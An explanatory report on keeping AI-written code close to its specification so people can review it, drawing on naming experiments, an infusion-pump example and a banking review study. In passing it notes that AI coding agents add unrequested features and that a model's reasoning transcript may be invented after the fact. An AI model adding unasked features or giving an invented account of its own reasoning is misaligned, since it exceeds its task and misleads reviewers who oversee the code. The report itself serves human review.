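# Keeping AI-generated code close to its reference specification so that human reviewers can check it

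## What it means for code to stay close to its specification

A reference specification is the document or program that defines what a piece of code must do and that people judge the code against. The programmers of a login service work from published internet standards, a tax agency's programmers work from the statute, and the maker of an infusion pump writes a requirements document before coding starts. A team moving an old system to a new programming language often has no better specification than the old program itself, because customers already rely on whatever it does. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software in medical devices, repeats the legal definition of a specification, "a document that states requirements", and notes that a specification usually also indicates how to check conformity.

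AI systems now write a large share of new software, including software that must implement specifications of this kind. A human reviewer then has to compare the code with the specification, and the difficulty depends partly on how closely the two resemble each other.

The comparison matters most for high-assurance software, where failure is serious enough that the makers must show evidence that the software is correct. Typical examples are flight controls and cryptographic libraries. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (US National Academies, 2025) describes assurance as the customer's confidence that a product will behave correctly in all circumstances and withstand attack. The goal is a product that does what it is supposed to do, "and no more or less".

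Keeping code close to its specification implies a review in two directions. The FDA asks device makers to verify that the code implements each element of the design specification, which exposes missing requirements, and that each module and function traces back to some element of it, which exposes features that nobody requested. Testing alone does not settle either matter. The FDA points out that tests can exercise all of a program's code without showing that all the necessary functions are present, because they cannot exercise code that was never written. The guidance is old, but the FDA has since replaced only its section on production equipment and quality-system software.

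Reviewing code against its specification can be no better than the specification itself. The National Academies committee imagines a network service specified to take a line of input, parse it and execute it. Reviewers could gather excellent evidence that the service meets this specification, but it would still run any command a stranger sent it.

### Form and behaviour

Fidelity of form is how closely code keeps the specification's names, structure (the order of the steps and their division into parts) and style (loops, formulas and idiom). Divergence of form is a difference in any of these, and it need not change what the code does. Drift is a difference between what the code does and what the specification requires, including any requirement the code omits.

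Code can be structured differently from its specification and still be correct, as long as it produces the results the specification requires. WHATWG, the browser makers' group that maintains the HTML standard, explicitly allows this. Its standards set out many browser features as numbered steps, and *Infra*, the document that defines their common vocabulary, lets programmers implement those steps "in any manner, so long as the end result is equivalent". WHATWG wrote the steps to be easy to follow, not to run fast. A JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs a page's programs, probably has many code paths for what the standard presents as a single algorithm, each tuned for speed or memory. Following the standard's structure there would be a poor choice for anyone who cares about performance.

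Code can drift from its specification without any visible defect. A program may be tidy and never crash but still omit something the specification requires. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial case study of security software for vehicles, reports that conventional code scanners do not detect such inconsistencies, because detecting them requires comparing the code with the specification.

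### A rule with eight checks

Suppose the specification of an infusion pump requires it to run eight checks in a fixed order before delivering a drug, stop at the first check that fails, and show the alarm for that check. Two programmers implement this rule. Version A has one function for each check, with the same names and order as the specification. Version B has the same eight checks, but its author renamed them, merged them into four functions, and put them in a different order.

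| Clause of the rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient: the wristband matches the prescription | `check_patient` | `verifyOrder`, runs 5th |
| 2. Drug: the syringe label matches the prescription | `check_drug` | `verifyOrder`, runs 3rd |
| 3. Expiry: the drug is in date | `check_expiry` | `isStale`, runs 8th |
| 4. Concentration: the label matches the prescription | `check_concentration` | `verifyOrder`, runs 4th |
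| 5. Dose: the total is at or below the limit | `check_dose` | `withinBounds`, runs 7th |
| 6. Rate: the flow is at or below the limit | `check_rate` | `withinBounds`, runs 6th |
| 7. Air: the sensor finds no bubble in the line | `check_air` | `systemReady`, runs 2nd |
| 8. Battery: the charge will last the infusion | `check_battery` | `systemReady`, runs 1st |

Version B can be entirely correct. Suppose it runs all eight tests, collects the failures, and shows the alarm that ranks highest in a list that follows the rule's order. As long as no test changes anything in the pump, a nurse could not tell the two versions apart. Version A can be wrong even though its names and order match the rule. If `check_rate` takes the flow in millilitres per minute and compares it with a limit in millilitres per hour, it will accept a flow up to sixty times the limit.

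So resemblance proves nothing about correctness. What it changes is the amount of work between the reviewer and a verdict. With version A the reviewer makes eight comparisons, each between a clause and the function that bears its name. With version B the reviewer first has to find out which test belongs to which clause. In the worst case clause 1 matches only the last of eight candidates, clause 2 only the last of the remaining seven, and so on, which gives

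$$8+7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 36$$

candidate comparisons. That happens when the code runs the tests in exactly the reverse order and the reviewer always starts from the top. For the order in the table, the same procedure takes 27.

These figures illustrate a worst case and are not measurements. A real reviewer would search the code for the word "air", or follow the sensor reading to where it is used, and would rarely try every candidate. The count also assumes that every comparison takes the same effort, although a reviewer can tell a battery test from a wristband test at a glance. How the count grows is more instructive than its size. For n clauses the worst case is n(n+1)/2 comparisons, so a specification with 80 clauses needs 80 comparisons when the names match and up to 3,240 when they do not.

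### What the reviewer loses

The search takes time and attention that the reviewer needs for judging whether the test does what the clause requires. The unit error in `check_rate` is hard to notice even when the reviewer knows which line to look at. Attribution, which means identifying the particular clause that the code violates, also gets harder. A reviewer may suspect that something in `withinBounds` is wrong without being able to say whether it breaks clause 5, clause 6 or neither.

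A missing step is easier to overlook in version B than in version A. If the air check is deleted from version A, the list of calls goes straight from `check_rate` to `check_battery`, and anyone comparing it with the rule sees seven calls where there should be eight. In version B, the reviewer has to confirm that no test in any of the four functions looks for air, and a single false match could mislead them. For example, if `systemReady` contains a condition called `lineOk`, which reports only whether the tube is attached, a tired reviewer may well mistake it for the air check and tick off clause 7.

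Staying close to the specification also helps a reviewer tell a deliberate change from a mistake. Suppose the author of version A kept seven checks in place and moved the battery check to the top. The reviewer would notice the move and ask why, and a comment in the code could explain it (perhaps the hardware engineers wanted the pump to refuse early when the charge is low). In version B the author moved nearly everything, so the reviewer learns nothing from seeing that a particular check has moved. Suppose also that `withinBounds` rejects a dose exactly equal to the limit, although the rule allows it. This could be a deliberate safety margin or a mistaken comparison sign, and when the code differs from the specification nearly everywhere, the reviewer has little evidence to tell which.

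The last loss appears only when the specification changes. Suppose the manufacturer revises clause 5 so that the dose limit depends on the patient's weight. In version A the programmer edits `check_dose`, and the reviewer starts with that function. In version B the dose test shares `withinBounds` with the rate test, so an edit for clause 5 can alter the behaviour of clause 6, and the reviewer has to work out the overlap before knowing what to read again. Version A does not confine the effects of a change completely, since its functions may share data, and the FDA warns that seemingly insignificant changes in code can cause serious problems elsewhere in a program. The FDA analysed 3,140 recalls of medical devices from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, or 79%, a change made after the product's first release introduced the defect. The figures are decades old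 and do not show whether the form of the code played a part, but they do show why it should be easy to repeat a review after every change.

Version A also creates a risk. A function called `check_air` that always returns "pass" hides the missing requirement better than a gap in the list would, and a reviewer who reads only function names will approve it. Matching the specification's form helps reviewers find the right code faster, but they still have to read that code. Experiments with programmers have partly answered how much names help or mislead readers.

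### When the author is an AI system

Human programmers rename and merge functions too, but a reviewer who finds a colleague's code hard to follow can ask why the battery test runs first, or remember that this colleague always puts the quick tests at the top.

Much of that disappears when an AI agent writes the code. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues worked with JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They asked 17 practitioners, nearly all of whom had repeatedly reviewed AI-generated changes to three or more files, to write down what made such reviews hard. Seven of the 17 later sketched better tools, and 43 people then rated an animated prototype. The researchers observe that a reviewer cannot question a language model about its intent, and that a transcript of the model's reasoning, where one exists, may be invented after the fact. A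 reviewer can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses over time, but a model's are uneven and vary from one run to the next. The researchers did not measure the size of changes themselves, but they cite earlier work by Zhong and colleagues for the point that AI-generated changes are typically larger and touch more files than human ones.

The participants produced 64 notes, which the researchers sorted into twelve topics. "Broken code" had the most notes, with 13, followed by "intent misalignment" with 8. "Overcomplexity" had 6 and "inconsistent style" had 4. In this report's terms, intent misalignment is close to drift, while overcomplexity and inconsistent style, which together account for 10 of the 64 notes, are close to divergence of form. When the participants voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to "trust", 5 to "lack of control" and none to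 "quality".

Heander and colleagues argue that review is difficult mainly because the agent presents strong and weak passages with the same confidence, so reviewers fall back on reading every line. They consider trouble in parsing the code secondary. If they are right, familiar names and a familiar order will not help a reviewer identify which lines to suspect. But their study concerned everyday changes to software, where the intent is in a prompt and in the developer's head, and it did not test review against a reference specification. Where there is a specification, a mismatch between a clause and the function that bears its name shows reviewers where to look, without relying on the model's account of its own confidence. The participants seem to have wanted something similar. One of their sketches divides a change into small units and links each to the part of the prompt that it serves.

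Microsoft's *Developer and AI Code Reviewer* (2025), a blog post for teams that use .NET, the company's programming platform, gives the most specific list of ways AI-generated code departs from the code around it. Microsoft warns reviewers that AI often adds unnecessary layers of abstraction. In one sample comment, a reviewer tells Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that a component is already abstract and needs no further interface. Names can be inconsistent, as with `WithHostPort` beside `WithBrowserPort`, and formatting and style can vary. The tools may also expose more functions to outside callers than intended. Microsoft advises teams to keep each change small. The post is practitioners' advice without data behind these points, and a reader's comment beneath it says its author acknowledged that AI wrote it. It also dates from October 2025, and coding models have changed a great deal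 since, so some of these problems may be less common now.

Like version B of the pump rule, an extra layer of abstraction adds a division that the specification does not have. Unrequested features are worse, since they change what the code does. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) observes that AI-generated code looks plausible even when it includes features outside the specification or material carried over from training data. Suppose the pump software remembers a successful wristband scan for ten minutes so that the nurse doesn't have to scan again. This would be sensible in many products, but here it could let a drug go to the patient in the next bed. A reviewer would notice the addition at once in version A, where it would be a ninth function with no matching clause, but could easily miss it in version B, where it would be a few more lines inside `verifyOrder`. *ReqToCode*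 (2026) notes that code normally has no links to the clauses it implements unless a developer adds them.

Limited review capacity seems to be a bigger problem than carelessness. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that developers reviewed code labelled as AI-generated as thoroughly as code labelled as human work, and many reported using the same strategy for both. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the first figure.

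If reviewers are already careful and short of time, it is easier to change the code they receive than the way they review it. Heander and colleagues judged that broken code and intent misalignment, the two most frequent complaints in their workshop, are better dealt with while the AI generates the code than afterwards in review. Divergence of form seems suited to the same approach. An instruction to keep eight names in eight places takes one line in a prompt, while a reviewer who receives version B has to match it to the specification by hand, and again after each revision. Microsoft notes that AI tools tend to fall back on generic practices without explicit guidance, so a model given the pump rule may not keep its names and order unless the developer asks for them.

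## Experiments on how names and structure affect code reading

Researchers have run experiments on how people read code since at least 1979. Typically they take a short program, change one feature, such as its variable names, and measure how quickly or reliably people find a planted defect. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) examined 95 such experiments in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* and concluded that the designs vary so much that the results are hard to compare. The experiments still give a rough idea of how much names matter, but they provide less evidence about structure.

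### Names and the time needed to find a defect

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to read six 15-line functions each. Three functions contained a semantic defect, meaning that the code ran but gave a wrong result, and three a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. The researchers wrote every function in three versions, with names that were full words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or letters in alphabetical order (`a`, `b`). Every developer saw all three kinds of name, so the researchers could compare each person's speed across them.

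When names were words, the developers found 0.78 semantic defects per minute, about 19% more than with abbreviations (0.65) or letters (0.66). The median time fell from roughly 100 seconds to 84. The effect size was 0.32, which is the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal curve, about 63% of developers would be faster with words. The type of name made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, which people can do without understanding the code.

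Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a login function that compares the password with the stored user name. The mistake is easy to see in `password == user`, but in `p == u1` readers can see it only if they remember what both names mean.

The experiment measured only speed. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed to find a defect after three attempts, so the 19% is not evidence about recall, the share of defects that a reviewer finds. The developers also knew that every function contained a defect, which a reviewer of real code does not know.

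*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short but sensible names, such as `lowercase`, with fuller ones, such as `lowercaseFirstLetter`. This is closer to a choice programmers really face than a test of names like `a` and `b`. The researchers gave 88 Java programmers, with a median age of 23, four programs of 27 lines each. The fuller names cut the time to find a semantic defect by 29.5 seconds, or 14% (effect size 0.27). That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the number of failed attempts did not change.

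Most of the gain came from the more experienced half of the group, who had programmed for at least seven years. Their average time fell from 208 seconds to 160. The less experienced half went from 238 to 226, a drop that could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show that the two halves really differ. A real difference would matter here, since reviewers of high-assurance software tend to be experienced.

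Findings on abbreviations conflict. Hofmeister and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which abbreviations did about as well as words, and they suspect that the results differ because of how the researchers shortened the names. `isPriNum` still resembles `isPrimeNumber`, whereas `rqs` could stand for almost anything. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) also cites work by Scanniello et al. in which full names did not help novice programmers find and fix faults. Names probably help to the extent that they tell readers something they could not easily guess, so an abbreviation that everyone recognises loses little.

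### Misleading names and untidy structure

Variable names can also make code harder to understand. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain six methods (functions that belong to a class) from widely used Java libraries. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and received the real names in stages. In three of the six methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to poor or even misleading names. Nine developers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from those names. Still, the code came from popular libraries, so bad names are evidently not limited to beginners' work.

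In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues asked 25 students to find planted bugs in Java methods of 30 to 40 lines. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked, and a headband measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which rises with mental effort. For one version of the code, the researchers chose misleading names, such as a name beginning with `set` for a method that only looked something up and a singular name for a list, and wrote some comments that contradicted the code. For another, they made the structure worse by breaking the indentation, removing comments and adding variables, parameters and conditions.

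| Version of the code | Bugs found | Average time (min:sec) | Mental effort against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 of 17 | 3:21 | – |
| Misleading names and comments | 13 of 20 | 5:13 | Significantly higher |
| Poor structure | 11 of 20 | 4:03 | No significant difference |
| Both | 8 of 18 | 4:57 | No significant difference |

The success rates differ in the expected direction, but the samples are small. Even the widest gap, 13 of 17 against 8 of 18, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The evidence that misleading names increase mental effort is stronger (p = 0.005). The increase extended to parts of the code that the researchers had not changed, so a few bad names seem to make the surrounding code harder to read.

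Structure may still matter despite the results in the last column, since students found fewer bugs in the badly structured code than in the code with misleading names. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that effort may stay low when readers do not understand the code well enough to work through it in their heads. Conversely, *Towards a Cognitive Model of Dynamic Debugging* reports that the way names were constructed changed the load on programmers' brains but did not significantly change their overall performance.

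In the Fakhoury experiment, the researchers added a comment describing a condition that the code did not implement. Six participants pointed this out afterwards, and all six said they had spent time searching the code for the condition. The researchers treated the comment as a nuisance, but in a review against a specification, the same search would have revealed a missing requirement. Readers can evidently notice such a gap when the text is directly above the code, though it takes them time.

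There is little evidence on the kind of structure that matters for fidelity of form, which is whether code keeps its specification's order and division into parts. Fakhoury and colleagues made code messy, but code can be tidy and still depart from its specification in these ways. Neuroscience News' *Reading Confusing Code Triggers Linguistic Correction Brain Waves* describes an experiment in which 24 programmers read small, counter-intuitive constructs while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The constructs produced a response like the one that follows an unexpected turn in a sentence. This suggests that unfamiliar style makes individual lines harder to read, but we can't infer from it what happens when an author merges three steps into one function or runs them in another order.

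### How often two people choose the same name

If good programmers naturally arrived at the same names, nobody would need to ask for the specification's names. Feitelson and colleagues tested this with 234 students and professional developers, who read short descriptions of programming problems and named the variables, constants and functions. If a share $p_i$ of the participants chose name $i$, the chance that two of them chose the same name is

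$$P = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Across 47 naming questions, the median probability that two programmers chose the same name was 6.9%, with a range from 2.5% to 64.6%. At the median rate, two programmers independently naming an infusion pump's eight checks would disagree on all eight names more than half the time.

The wording of the description strongly influenced the names participants chose. Most participants were native Hebrew speakers who programmed in English, so the researchers could describe the same problem in either language. For a problem about a credit card that awards benefit points, almost everyone who read the English description used "benefit" in their names, while those who read the Hebrew one also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". The chance that two participants gave the constant for the monthly maximum exactly the same name was 12.7% with the English description and 3.4% with the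 Hebrew one. An author who has the specification open will therefore tend to borrow its words, but usually not its complete names.

Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, checked these findings by a different method. They showed participants real code with meaningless names and asked for better ones. Names again varied widely, and two developers rarely chose the same one. They also cite a separate replication with Chinese descriptions that had largely the same results. As in the original work, teaching people to choose the concepts first, then the words, then their arrangement produced better names. They also tried a shortcut of their own, merely telling people that longer names are better, but this did not improve the names. By analogy, telling an AI system to "use descriptive names" may achieve less than giving it a list of the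 names to use.

Neither team tested whether language models borrow words from a specification as readily as people do. Microsoft warns that AI tools fall back on generic practices, which suggests that developers should not count on models to do so.

Variation in names does limited damage because people mostly understand names that others chose, though they can misunderstand the details. Asked about a function `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 participants thought that it calculated the amount due and 36 thought that it transferred the money. Both are sensible readings of a good name, so only a definition elsewhere can show which is meant. A reader finds that definition faster if it uses the same name.

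### From good names to the specification's names

None of these experiments compared the specification's names with other names of equal quality. A reviewer who finds `withinBounds` where the specification says "dose" still has a reasonable name to work with, unlike one who finds `rqs`. The argument for keeping the specification's vocabulary is that reviewers then don't have to translate the code's names into the specification's terms and remember each pairing as they read.

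The best evidence for this is that developers in Hofmeister's experiment were slower when variables were named with letters than with words, even though a comment above every function listed what each variable stood for. They also scrolled back to the comment more often with letters. A translation table evidently does not eliminate the extra time that translating takes. However, the developers could see only seven lines at a time, so going back to the comment took more effort than it would on a normal screen.

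The 19% figure should not be applied to specification review, where the true figure could be lower or higher. Replacing a name with letters removes its meaning and forces the reader to translate, whereas a good synonym keeps most of the meaning, so synonyms probably have a smaller effect. However, Hofmeister's developers translated only a handful of names and were given the answers, while a reviewer may have to match hundreds of terms across a long document, usually without a list.

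The experiments also differ from specification review in the direction of reading. Wyrich and colleagues distinguish bottom-up comprehension, in which the reader works from the lines of code towards their purpose, from top-down comprehension, in which the reader starts with an expectation and looks for the code that fits it. They collected only bottom-up experiments, and use Hofmeister's as their worked example. A reviewer with a specification works largely top-down, since each clause sets an expectation. Names ought to matter at least as much in that kind of reading, because the reviewer searches for them, but this is an inference.

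A name that matches the specification may hide a faulty function. Fakhoury's results are also relevant to this risk, because a name becomes misleading when its code has drifted from the specification. Whether matching names expose more errors than they hide probably depends on how closely people read, and existing research on AI-written code has not settled the question. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* tested how readers reacted to the label on the code, not to its names.

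### When the specification's own names are terse

Many technical standards use mathematical notation, and there the two aims of naming conflict. Suppose a cryptographic standard defines one step of a calculation as three assignments, carried out from left to right:

$$t \leftarrow \zeta \cdot f[j+k], \qquad f[j+k] \leftarrow f[j] - t, \qquad f[j] \leftarrow f[j] + t$$

A programmer could keep the standard's symbols `t`, `zeta` and `f`, or rename them `scaledTerm`, `rootPower` and `coefficients`. Suppose the code performs the last two assignments in the wrong order, so it overwrites `f[j]` before using its old value and produces a wrong result. A reviewer comparing the code with the standard side by side can see the swap without understanding the mathematics if the symbols match, but has to translate three lines first if the code uses the descriptive names. However, someone who opens the file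 without the standard learns almost nothing from `f`, and Hofmeister's results suggest that this reader will be slower.

Those results may overstate the problem. Hofmeister and colleagues assigned letters in alphabetical order so that they would carry no meaning, whereas the symbols in a standard usually follow a convention. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues extracted the variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found that programmers widely use single letters other than the loop counter `i`. In a review of this research, Feitelson and colleagues conclude that the right single letter can convey meaning. Hofmeister and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may memorise the common abbreviations of a large program and suffer no penalty afterwards. A cryptographer who works with the standard every week may find `zeta` as readable as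 `i`.

A more practical difficulty is that there are few short symbols, so they get reused with different meanings. *Identifier Name Similarities* (Wong, Abe and colleagues, 2025) examines names in five open-source Java projects and gives an example in which `b` stands for two different kinds of data. The paper does not test how such collisions affect readers. A long standard may well use `t` for one thing in one algorithm and something else in another, and code that copies its names will copy the ambiguity.

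For high-assurance code with a published standard, the standard's symbols still seem the better choice inside a function. Reviewers establish that the code is right by comparing it with the standard, and they have to repeat the comparison after every revision. Avidan and Feitelson found that the names of a function's parameters (its inputs) generally matter more to readers than the names of variables used only inside it. So a sensible compromise would be to keep `t` and `zeta` in the body, give the function a descriptive name, and explain its inputs in a comment. Hofmeister's experiment suggests that the comment will only partly make up for the short names when a reader doesn't have the standard. Where people will mostly read the code without the standard, descriptive names are probably worth the extra work in review.

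### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would need pairs of programs that behave identically and differ only in their names. One program in each pair would use the specification's names. For the other, developers could read the specification in a second language and choose their own English names, as in Feitelson's experiment. Judges who had never seen the specification would compare the two sets of names, and the researchers would keep only the pairs rated equally good. This would remove the main weakness of the existing evidence, which is that it comes from comparing good names with bad ones.

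Half of the participants would receive the code with its specification and look for drift. The other half would receive only the code and explain what it does. The researchers should use at least one specification in ordinary words and one in mathematical symbols. They should plant several kinds of drift, including a missing requirement and a wrong calculation under a correct name, and leave some programs without any. Participants should not know in advance how many instances of drift there are. The researchers would record time, recall, false alarms and correct attribution.

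If shared vocabulary saves reviewers a translation step, the specification's names should help when reviewers have the specification and make little difference when they don't. Terse symbols should help in the first case and hinder reviewers in the second. If reviewers work faster with the specification's names but miss more wrong calculations hidden under correct names, this would show that the names can lead to misplaced trust. Testing a version of the code with other names and a table translating them would show whether a table is good enough. Testing another version with the original names but a different order and division into functions would provide the missing evidence on structure.

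The experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 90 people, each reading both kinds of code, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, which is about the size that Hofmeister and Schankin found. The difference between two sets of good names is likely to be smaller. If it is half as large, they would need about 350 people, about four times as many as Schankin and colleagues had. Comparing reviewers who have the specification with readers who lack it would take even more people.

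## An experiment on reviewing AI-written banking code with and without a specification

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small 2026 study by Nitin Garg. Five reviewers with three to ten years of experience looked for drift in two AI-written banking services. Each reviewer had an approved specification for one service and only the public interface for the other. A public interface lists the operations that other programs can call.

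The services let callers open accounts, deposit and transfer money, accrue interest, set a daily withdrawal limit and print statements. Reviewers worked alone, without running the code, searching the web or using an AI assistant. Which service came with a specification varied between reviewers. This only roughly cancels out differences between the services, because five people can't be split evenly, though Garg considers it enough.

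Garg established which drifts were real by reading the source code against twenty named invariants (conditions that must always hold), and counted eleven in one service and ten in the other. An automated test suite had missed defects that the reviewers correctly reported. If the reviewers' reports helped to complete the list of real drifts, the list may still omit drifts that everybody overlooked, in which case true recall would be lower than the published figures.

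### One rule in three layers

The specification consisted of business requirements, a high-level design that defined components and interfaces, and a low-level design that stated what each method must do. All three include the rule for transfers, which relies on an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the bank can recognise a repeat.

| Layer | What it requires of a transfer |
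|---|---|
| Business requirements | Move the money atomically (completely or not at all), at most once per key, without creating or destroying any |
| High-level design | Offer a `transfer` operation that takes `from_id`, `to_id`, `amount` and `idempotency_key`; keep transfers, validation and the audit history as distinct subsystems |
| Low-level design | Look up both accounts; if an earlier transfer used this key, return its result; check the funds, and stop without changing either account if they are too low; debit and credit as a single unit; add a record to both histories |

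Reviewers could cite four invariants for this rule: `transfer_idempotent`, `transfer_atomic_on_fail`, `transfer_moves_funds` and `assets_conserved`.

To see why the third layer matters, suppose the code drifts from the specification and checks the funds before it looks at the key. A customer with 100 euros sends 80. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never arrives, so their phone repeats the request with the same key. The code finds only 20 euros and reports that the transfer failed. The money moved once and none of it disappeared, so the code satisfies the business requirement, but it violates the low-level design, which requires it to return the earlier result. A reviewer who has the low-level design can identify the broken clause, while one who has only the interface may notice the strange answer but be unsure whether the bank intended it.

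### What the reviewers found

| Measure (average per review) | With specification | Interface only | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.69 |
| Attribution | 0.81 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Drifts found | 5.6 | 5.4 | – |
| Time in minutes | 48.4 | 26.7 | 0.043 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.068 |

The specification made almost no difference to recall. The five reviewers' averages add up to 28 drifts found with it and 27 without, and in both conditions they missed nearly half of the drifts. They also worked 81% longer with the specification because they went through the invariants method by method, so the number of drifts they found per hour fell from about twelve to seven.

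Garg counted a finding as attributed only if the reviewer tied it to a named invariant. Reviewers with the specification did this for 81% of their findings. Those without it never did, and they repeatedly wrote that they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended".

### How much the numbers can support

Reviewers without the list scored 0 because they couldn't cite named invariants they had never seen, and Garg acknowledges that this result is structural. The gap between 0.81 and 0 therefore doesn't measure better judgement. Reviewers with the list still left about a fifth of their findings unattributed, which is more informative than the gap.

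A fairer comparison would let the interface-only reviewers describe the broken rule in their own words, and have someone else match their descriptions to the invariants. A reviewer who writes "a repeated request should get the first answer again" has identified the rule without knowing its name. This scoring would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since reviewers who can't tell whether a behaviour is intended can't say which rule it breaks.

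The p-values are also too low. Garg used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each reviewer's two results by size and asks how easily chance could produce such a lopsided pattern. With five reviewers there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of pluses and minuses, and in two of them all the signs agree. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{32} = 0.0625$$

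The reported 0.043 comes from approximating the test with a normal curve. By chance alone, the ranks on one side would add up to 7.5 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13.75} \approx 3.71$. A sum of zero is 2.02 standard deviations below that average, which gives 0.043. The approximation is poor for so few pairs, and on the exact test neither attribution nor time reaches the usual 5% threshold. An exact one-sided test would give 0.031, but it is appropriate only if the researcher chose the direction in advance. Garg advises reading the results as evidence of a consistent direction, which is reasonable because a value of 0.043 implies that all five reviewers took longer with the specification.

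The small sample also weakens the finding on recall. With five pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, so the p-value of 0.69 doesn't rule out that the specification improved recall substantially or reduced it somewhat.

Confidence rose by 0.8 points while recall did not change. The reported p-value of 0.068 is what the same approximation gives if four reviewers became more confident and one didn't change, in which case the exact value would be 0.125. If the rise is real, it is a risk. Working through twenty invariants feels thorough, and a manager who sees all twenty ticked may well approve a release that still contains half of its drifts. The reviewers may have had good reason to feel surer about the problems they reported, since they could point to a clause for most of them, but they had no such reason to feel surer that they had found everything. Review forms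 could ask separately how confident reviewers are in the problems they reported and how confident they are that they found them all.

### Why recall may have stayed flat

Banking rules may be easy to guess. An experienced programmer knows without a specification that a transfer shouldn't create money. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how well language models catch errors using only this kind of knowledge, by giving them short functions with one planted error each and no specification. Claude found five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Results varied much more when the code broke a convention of a specialised field. Four models reviewed a function that ignored the medical coding rule that an external cause of injury can't be the main diagnosis, and all of them missed the error in all five runs. Another function swapped the fuel reserves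 for jet and piston aircraft. Claude judged the swapped values correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error every time.

Zietsman says these are small demonstrations with errors chosen to make the point. The reviewers were also models. Still, the demonstrations suggest that a specification improves recall mainly where its rules are arbitrary. So Garg's result shouldn't be extended to a tax code or an aviation standard, which are full of thresholds that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

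Another possible reason is that a list narrows attention. *SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool that checks code against 140 written rules, and warns that a model given the rules at the start may treat them as a checklist and overlook problems, including some that the rules cover. The tool therefore also has a model review the code without the rules and look up the relevant ones afterwards. Developers adopted 42% of the full tool's suggestions, 37% when the researchers removed this second route, and 22% when the model had no rules. These figures measure adoption rather than recall, and people may behave differently from models. But the two groups in Garg's study could have had equal recall while finding different drifts. If they did, reviewers would benefit from reading the code once before opening the specification and again with it.

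### What the study implies for fidelity of form

Garg varied whether reviewers had a specification, but not how closely the code followed it. Even the interface-only reviewers had some of the specification's vocabulary, because the operation name `set_daily_withdraw_limit` shows that there is a limit to enforce. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about whether code should keep its specification's names and order.

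Reviewers spent the extra 21.7 minutes reading the specification, finding the code for each invariant, judging it and writing down the clause. Matching the code's names and order to the specification's can mainly shorten the search, so for a program of this size it would probably save well under 22 minutes per review.

A mishap in Zietsman's work gives a more direct hint. In the first run of the experiment on specialised conventions, comments inside the functions stated the conventions that the code broke. The model compared the code with these comments, so Zietsman had to replace the comments with neutral descriptions to test review without a specification. If code includes the wording of its specification, a reviewer can check the code against that wording even without the document, provided that someone copied it correctly.

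Garg separately tested ways of giving a specification to the model that writes the code. Asking a weak model for a specification and then the code in a single prompt gave a pass rate of 23.8%, the same as asking for the code directly. When the model wrote the specification first and implemented it in a fresh step, the rate rose to 45%. This result comes from four runs (p ≈ 0.18), and the two-step method also ran the model twice, which may account for some of the gain. A strong model gained only about two points from a specification. As models improve, specifications will probably matter less for improving the code and more for giving reviewers something to check it against.

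### Letting language models do the comparison

A person takes 48 minutes to compare the code with the specification and still misses half the drifts, so it is natural to give the job to a model. Garg repeated the study with three language models and ninety reviews. Recall was 0.376 with the specification and 0.377 without it, while attribution was 0.67 with it and 0 without it. The models showed the same pattern as the human reviewers but found fewer drifts. The reviews all covered the same two programs, so they are not independent tests, and the close match in recall is weaker evidence than it looks.

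A model can also report drifts that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, using a correct and a faulty version of each program. On one of three collections of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to give a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. In nearly half of the 4,190 mistaken rejections that came with an explanation, the model claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In 14%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the text.

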